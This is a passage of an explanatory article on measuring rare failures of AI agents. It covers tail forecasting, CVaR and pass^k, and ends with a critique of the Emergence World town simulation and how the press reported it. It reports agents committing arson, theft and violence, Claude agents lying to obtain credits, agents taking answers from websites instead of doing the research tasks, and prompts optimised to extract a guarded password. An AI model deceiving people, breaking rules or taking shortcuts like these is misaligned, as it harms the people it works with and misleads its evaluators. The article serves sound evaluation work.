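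A simulated year is much longer, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every token in it. Suppose the logarithm of each message's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 messages, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, so weights typically differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6. After 3,600 messages, roughly a year in Vending-Bench 2, the standard deviation is 6 and the factor is about 400. A few runs with enormous weights then determine the estimate, and a test that misses them will give an estimate that is far too low. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but leave testing it to future work.

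### Extending the curve beyond the data

*Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict, from a few hundred test requests, how badly a model would respond to the worst of many thousands.

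A model's answer to a request is either harmful or not, but the probability p of a harmful answer is a continuous number, and it carries information even if every observed answer was harmless. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and rank the requests. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is often close to a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

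They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one request in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose one request in 100 has a p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1%. Then −ln p is 9.21 at the first point and 6.91 at the second, a ratio of 0.75. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again. The forecast is therefore p = 0.56% for one request in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

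Jones and colleagues tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For harmful requests, the forecast for the worst one was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, Jones and colleagues' method had an average error of 5 percentage points.

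They also describe the method's limits. With only ten scores, the line depends on which requests happen to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. They assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, although they expect the method to work at larger scales.

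### From single answers to whole years

To use this method on a simulated business, testers have to choose what replaces the request. It could be a scenario, such as a particular town with particular suppliers. Then p would be the probability that a run of that scenario ends in bankruptcy. Estimating p takes many runs of each scenario, whereas Jones and colleagues could often get a probability from a single calculation by the model. When they had to sample answers, they drew 100 or more for each request. At 100 runs each, even 100 scenarios would take 10,000 runs.

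An option that takes less computation is to measure how bad each run got and extrapolate to worse outcomes. Suppose that in 300 runs, the largest loss during the year was more than $2,000 in 30 runs and more than $3,000 in three. The extra $1,000 makes a loss ten times rarer. Extending that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts losses above $5,000 in 1 run out of 10,000.

The prediction holds only if losses above $3,000 follow the same pattern as smaller ones. Suppose a shop that has lost $3,500 can't afford new stock and nearly always goes on to lose $5,000. The line predicts that about one run in 320 reaches $3,500, so the true rate of $5,000 losses would be about 30 times the forecast. The 300 runs could easily contain no loss above $3,500 and so give no sign of the error. Such feedback is common in simulated businesses, as in the E-Commerce Bench shop whose storage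 fees increased while its cash ran out. Extrapolating from a straight line is therefore riskier for long runs than for single answers.

Later work supports this caution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user requests marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst request was too low. Angell and colleagues had better results with reworded versions of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the versions and closely predicted the risk from the other 70%. But both sets contained rewordings of the same requests, which makes the task easier than forecasting new kinds of request.

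Schwarzer and Niekum also tested an agent in a small grid world, where it has to reach a goal without entering a trap. They scored each layout by how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one, which can be calculated exactly in a world this small. They retrained the system to make the forecast fit it better, and this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 in the grid world and about 60 in a game about guarding a password. Developers can do this with their own models, but an outside tester has to take the model as it is. The grid world is also much simpler than a simulated year of running a shop, where nobody can calculate a scenario's expected result exactly.

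### Failures of a kind that no run has shown

The password game shows why a fitted curve can miss a failure completely. A model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Most requests were moderately difficult to resist, but 0.32% came from a program that had searched for the most effective wording. A test of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the curve can fit the moderately difficult requests perfectly and still give far too low an estimate of the worst results in the later set, because those come from a different group with its own tail.

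The same can happen in a simulated business. Suppose one run in 5,000 includes an e-mail from a supplier that leads the agent to give away all its stock. A set of 300 runs has a 94% chance of containing no such e-mail. In that case, the losses come from slow sales and bad purchases, and a curve fitted to the worst of them estimates the chance of larger losses from those same causes. More careful fitting doesn't help, because two systems can have the same distribution of results in ordinary runs and differ only in how they respond to that e-mail.

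Splitting and importance weighting can both miss an important path to failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a sample can look stable even when such a path is missing from it. Stress tests can reveal the missing path, but only if someone thinks to include the event that triggers it, such as a particular e-mail.

Ordinary runs put an upper bound on the risk from unknown causes, because the calculation doesn't depend on how a run fails. If 300 ordinary runs contain no catastrophe, the rate from all causes together is below 1.0%, with 95% confidence. A tester who has time for 900 runs might therefore use 300 as ordinary runs and the other 600 for splitting. If splitting gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for slow declines into bankruptcy, the tester can report that rate alongside the 1.0% upper bound for all causes together. A sudden failure that has not appeared in any run could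 still be almost a hundred times as common as the slow declines.

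## Reporting the runs and judging a published result

Bjarnason and colleagues complain that too few papers on agents state how many runs their scores are based on. Without that number, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval or tell whether a failure occurred in one run of three or one of thirty.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the outcome of every run. Thirty final balances fit on three lines, and readers can use them to calculate any figure that the testers left out. A summary for the invented shop might look like this:

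- Runs: 30 planned and 30 completed, each with its own seed
- Catastrophe: bankruptcy, the threshold chosen before the first run
- Number of catastrophes: 3 of 30, on days 88, 143 and 301 (10%, exact 95% interval 2% to 27%)
- Final balance: median $9,950, middle half of the runs $9,300 to $10,600
- Worst of the 30 runs: $0
- Excluded runs: none, though two resumed from a saved state after the simulator crashed
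- Logs: all 30 online

The bankruptcies need their own line because leaving them out would barely change the median and the middle half. The label "worst of the 30 runs" is better than "worst run" because the worst result tends to fall as testers add runs.

The line on exclusions matters because research teams follow different rules. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, counts every software error, including errors in the connection to the model, as a failure of the agent. An agent will look worse under this rule than under one that retries failed calls. Readers can allow for either rule if they know which one the testers used.

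Other people can use the logs of the bad runs to check whether the agent failed or the test was flawed. They can also apply their own threshold. For example, if a study counted only bankruptcies, a reader who worries about fraud can search its logs for lies to suppliers.

A small study can come close to this standard. *The Energy Society* runs every condition on the same five seeds and reports means with standard deviations, along with the share of runs in which each agent ran out of energy at least once. In the basic competitive version, none of the three smaller models ran out. Because the paper gives the number of runs, a reader can work out that each model's true rate could still be as high as 45%.

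### How bad the worst runs are

A count of catastrophes treats a shop that just crosses the threshold like one that loses everything. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, measures how bad the bad runs are. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the average return in a chosen worst fraction of runs. To calculate it for the worst 20%, sort the results, take the lowest fifth and average them. These are the figures for the three shops with the same median from the section on single scores:

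| Shape | Mean | Median | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| Skewed | $13,000 | $10,000 | $6,500 |
| Two groups | $9,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

CVaR depends heavily on the share of worst runs chosen. For the shop with two groups of runs, it is $0 for the worst 10%, $5,000 for the worst 20% and $8,000 for the worst half. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, therefore requires testers to fix the share, the measure of loss and the acceptable limit before they look at the results. An agent passes only if a confidence bound on its CVaR is within the limit, since the estimate alone may be too low by chance. If the loss includes an assumed figure, such as the cost of repairing a mistake, the testers should say that the result depends on it.

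CVaR needs many runs because it averages only the worst few. The worst 10% is three runs out of 30 but only one out of ten, so with ten runs CVaR is just the worst result. The estimate is also too favourable on average. For the shop that goes bankrupt in 10% of its years and otherwise earns $10,000, the true CVaR for the worst 10% is $0. The average estimate is about $3,500 with ten runs, $2,100 with 30 and $700 with 300, because some sets have bankruptcies in fewer than 10% of the runs.

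*Tail-Influence Sampling* uses a short pilot to make better use of a limited budget. The pilot estimates which steps of a task most influence CVaR, and the method then samples the agent's behaviour at those steps more often. But if the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome at some step, the method samples that step too little.

CVaR gives no information beyond the catastrophe rate when the catastrophe has no size, such as the first forbidden act in a run. It is most useful for money, where a reader may want to know whether the bad years cost $2,000 or $20,000.

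### Succeeding every time

Another measure, *pass^k*, gives the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it for work that has to go right every time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = p^k.

For the shop that survives 90% of its years, pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59%, and pass^10 is 35%. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for five attempts is 99.999%. It suits a programmer who can test five programs and keep one that works, but the shop's owner has to get through all five years, so pass^k is the better measure. Pass^k also applies to a company with a thousand shops. If each has a 0.1% risk of bankruptcy in a year, the chance that none of them fails that year is 37%.

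Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, *τ-bench* uses the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 sets of five contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

This estimate is right on average but very coarse when n is small. With five runs and k = 5, there is only one set of five, so the estimate is 100% if every run succeeded and 0% otherwise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* has 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. It avoids these zeros by using (c/n)^k, which stays above zero if at least one attempt succeeded.

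Avoiding them makes the estimate too high on average. For the shop with a true pass^5 of 59%, five runs give an average estimate of 70%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this formula in effect draws the k runs with replacement, so the same lucky run can count several times. They also warn against averaging success rates over all tasks before applying the formula. An agent that always solves one task and never solves another has an average pass^5 of 50%, but applying the formula to its pooled success rate of 50% gives 0.5^5, or about 3%.

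The formula p^k is wrong if the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose shops go bankrupt only in recessions, which come one year in ten and bankrupt every shop. Each shop has a 90% chance of surviving a given year, and the chance that five shops all survive the same year is also 90%, not the 59% that p^k gives. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions of this kind can only raise pass^k above the independent value. It recommends treating a large gap between the two as a warning that the runs are not separate observations.

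### Princeton's reliability measurements

A group at Princeton University has turned repeated runs into a standard set of reliability scores. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, with five runs of each. They calculate twelve measures, grouped under four questions:

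| Group | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs agree? | Success or failure, choice and order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changes? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Accuracy of its stated confidence |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

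The consistency of success or failure on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five runs give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents, which solves 16.7% of the tasks, has the fifth-highest score on this measure, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because large models have more ways to attempt a task. It may also be partly because small models fail the same tasks every time.

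The score is also too high with few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2. The preprint's formula made scores too low. It gave 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed, even if four succeeded. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the group corrected it. Readers can catch such mistakes only if the researchers publish the formula.

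Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. This is a good decision, but their separate safety score still averages over severity. That score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, where a severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent with severe violations in 1% of its tasks gets 0.99, and so does one with minor violations in 4%. To tell these agents apart, a reader needs the violation rate and the average severity, which the tracker also lists.

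The group's first recommendation is to replace single runs in a fixed environment with repeated runs, varied conditions and new tests over time. It also wants developers to design agents for reliability, and companies to require minimum scores before they use an agent beyond a trial. Those requirements should be higher the more an agent does without a person checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent failing unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person.

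Rabanser and colleagues' own tests are too small to certify an agent against rare catastrophes. The ordinary customer-service runs total 130 conversations per model. Even if all 130 were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

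Their work gives another reason to read the logs of successful runs. On the research tasks, the group found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. It has since blocked such sites and removed an answer file that the agents could reach.

### Five towns, fifteen days

Emergence World is a useful test case for these standards because its results were dramatic and the press reported them widely. It simulated five towns with the same map, roles, rules and starting resources, and ten agents in each. A different model controlled all the agents in each of the first four towns, and the fifth town had agents from all four models. The agents constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge it, and died if it reached zero. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

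| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues report the survival figures in their paper and the crime totals in their blog post presenting the study. The Grok town lost all its agents in about four days and the GPT-5-mini town within seven.

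Crime totals were a poor guide to which towns collapsed. The town with the most crimes kept all its agents, while a town with only two crimes lost all of them because they neglected to keep themselves alive. The totals also cover different lengths of time. Grok's 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's 683 in fifteen both come to about 46 a day.

Some of the reported numbers don't match. The paper attributes 237 crimes to the agents of the mixed town, while the blog post gives 352. In the paper's table of crimes, an agent called Flora sets 28 fires, but the paper's description of the same town mentions 56. Different counting rules or different runs could explain these gaps. Either way, readers need the definition of each count.

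The definition of collapse causes a similar problem. In the paper, a town collapses if fewer than half of its agents remain operating at some point before the fifteen days end. Three of the five towns meet this definition, but the table of outcomes applies the label only to Grok's. The table labels the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which is defined as a category for towns with an intact population, even though all ten of that town's agents had died. Akkil and colleagues assigned the labels themselves. They call the categories intentionally coarse and are working on a more systematic method.

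### Several runs, one of them shown

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" with broadly consistent results, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They don't say how many runs they did or how the others turned out, and they released logs only for the representative runs.

Suppose "several" means three, and the Claude town survived each time. By the formula for clean runs, its collapse rate could still be as high as 63%. The ten survivors in a single town don't lower this limit, because they count as one observation.

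The repeated runs could still be good evidence that the towns differ. Suppose every run of the Grok town ended in collapse and no run of the Claude town did. If the two towns were equally prone to collapse and half of all the runs collapsed, a split this clean would happen 10% of the time with three runs of each town and 3% of the time with four. So if "several" means four or more and the outcomes were as consistent as Akkil and colleagues say, they have good reason to think that the Grok town collapses more often. The Claude town's own collapse rate would remain uncertain, with an upper limit of 53% after four runs without a collapse.

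Readers can't make this calculation with confidence, because it depends on the missing number and on what the authors regard as consistent. Two runs of the same town, one ending with three survivors and the other with none, might count as consistent if the labels are coarse. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) re-implemented the simulation and found large variation between runs with identical rules.

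Akkil and colleagues are open about most of this. They call their results "single-run claims, not model rankings" and present the towns as a demonstration of what the platform can reveal, for which one run is enough. They released the prompts and the logs of the runs they show, which is more than many studies do. They also checked their automatic search for lies against the simulator's records. In the mixed town, the check confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases the search had flagged.

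Some of their conclusions still go further than the runs support. They write that the towns had visibly diverged within a week, and that predicting a town's fate from its first days therefore looks feasible. But each published town had a different mix of models, so the early signs may only have reflected that mix, which was known from the first day. To test whether early signs predict collapse, they would need several runs of the same town, some that collapse and some that don't. The blog post also describes a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability because the town with the richest conversation was the most violent, but five towns are too few to establish such a rule.

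### From one run to a headline

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, reported in its headline that "Claude was the safest" and that Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. The article doesn't mention the repeated runs or the authors' warning about rankings. IFLScience's headline likewise attributed a violent crime spree to Grok itself.

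These headlines describe two towns roughly accurately, but readers will probably take them as claims about two models, which are much stronger. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the town where every agent was Grok, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Each town was run only once and the agents had different roles, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about treating 4.6% as a fixed trait of the model.

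Agents running the same model in the same town can also have very different records. Flora and Mira, which both ran on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper counts in the mixed town. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed three. If Flora had died in the first week, the town's total might have been much lower, even with the same models.

Which town was "safest" also depends on which acts count. The crime totals cover violence, theft and arson. The rules also prohibited deception, and the Claude town had the most confirmed cases. In 18 of them, an agent asked for credits, claiming to have none, when the records showed that it had some. The Grok town had four, though its agents were active for only a few days. Angelo could hardly have included these counts, because the blog post the article quotes doesn't report them. The journalists did not invent the ranking, since the post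 does say that Claude showed the strongest social stability.

Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, made the more careful claim that collapse "can emerge rapidly" when AI agents run a simulated society without human oversight, and one run can support that claim.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* asks in its headline whether the agents would do the same in the real world. More runs can't answer that question. Even a thousand would only give a precise collapse rate for the simulated town, where agents have a tool for arson and are encouraged to take action. The article also repeats the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but this doesn't seem to fit the Grok town, where agents were punching each other within hours of the start.

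### Possible, frequent or safe

Emergence World does show that some outcomes are possible. Ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast can all die within four days under these rules. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can commit crimes, even though they committed none in their own town. In the mixed town, Flora twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. That single run was enough to disprove the claim that Claude agents never steal in this simulation, which someone might have inferred from the Claude town.

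Such a proof requires a log showing that the event happened and that no software fault caused it. The proof applies only to the model version and rules of that run, and it doesn't reveal the cause. Akkil and colleagues plausibly suggest that Kade adopted the norms of its violent neighbours. But a Claude agent might also steal in one out of twenty towns populated only by Claude agents, and the published run of such a town would probably not have shown it.

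A single run that ends in collapse is also evidence of how often the system collapses. If testers chose the run in advance, they can say with 95% confidence that the collapse rate is at least 5%. For most real uses, that is enough to reject the system or investigate it. The 5% limit doesn't hold if someone picked the run afterwards because it was dramatic, since even a very rare collapse will turn up with enough attempts.

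A single run without a failure rules out almost nothing, and even many such runs can't prove that a system will never fail. They can only lower the upper limit on its failure rate to a level the user will accept.

### A checklist for readers

1. Find the number of runs for each system. If the publication says only "several", calculate with three.
2. Look for the outcome of every run. If there is only a "representative" one, find out who chose it and how.
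3. Check what counts as a catastrophe, whether the testers decided this beforehand, and whether their labels follow it.
4. Put an interval around the catastrophe count, even if the count is zero.
5. Compare worst results only between systems with the same number of runs.
6. Look for excluded or repeated runs, and for the treatment of failed calls.
7. Read the log of at least one bad run, if the testers have published it.
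8. Compare the headline with the evidence. One run can support "this can happen", but "this happens often", "this model is safer" and "this would happen in the real world" each need more.
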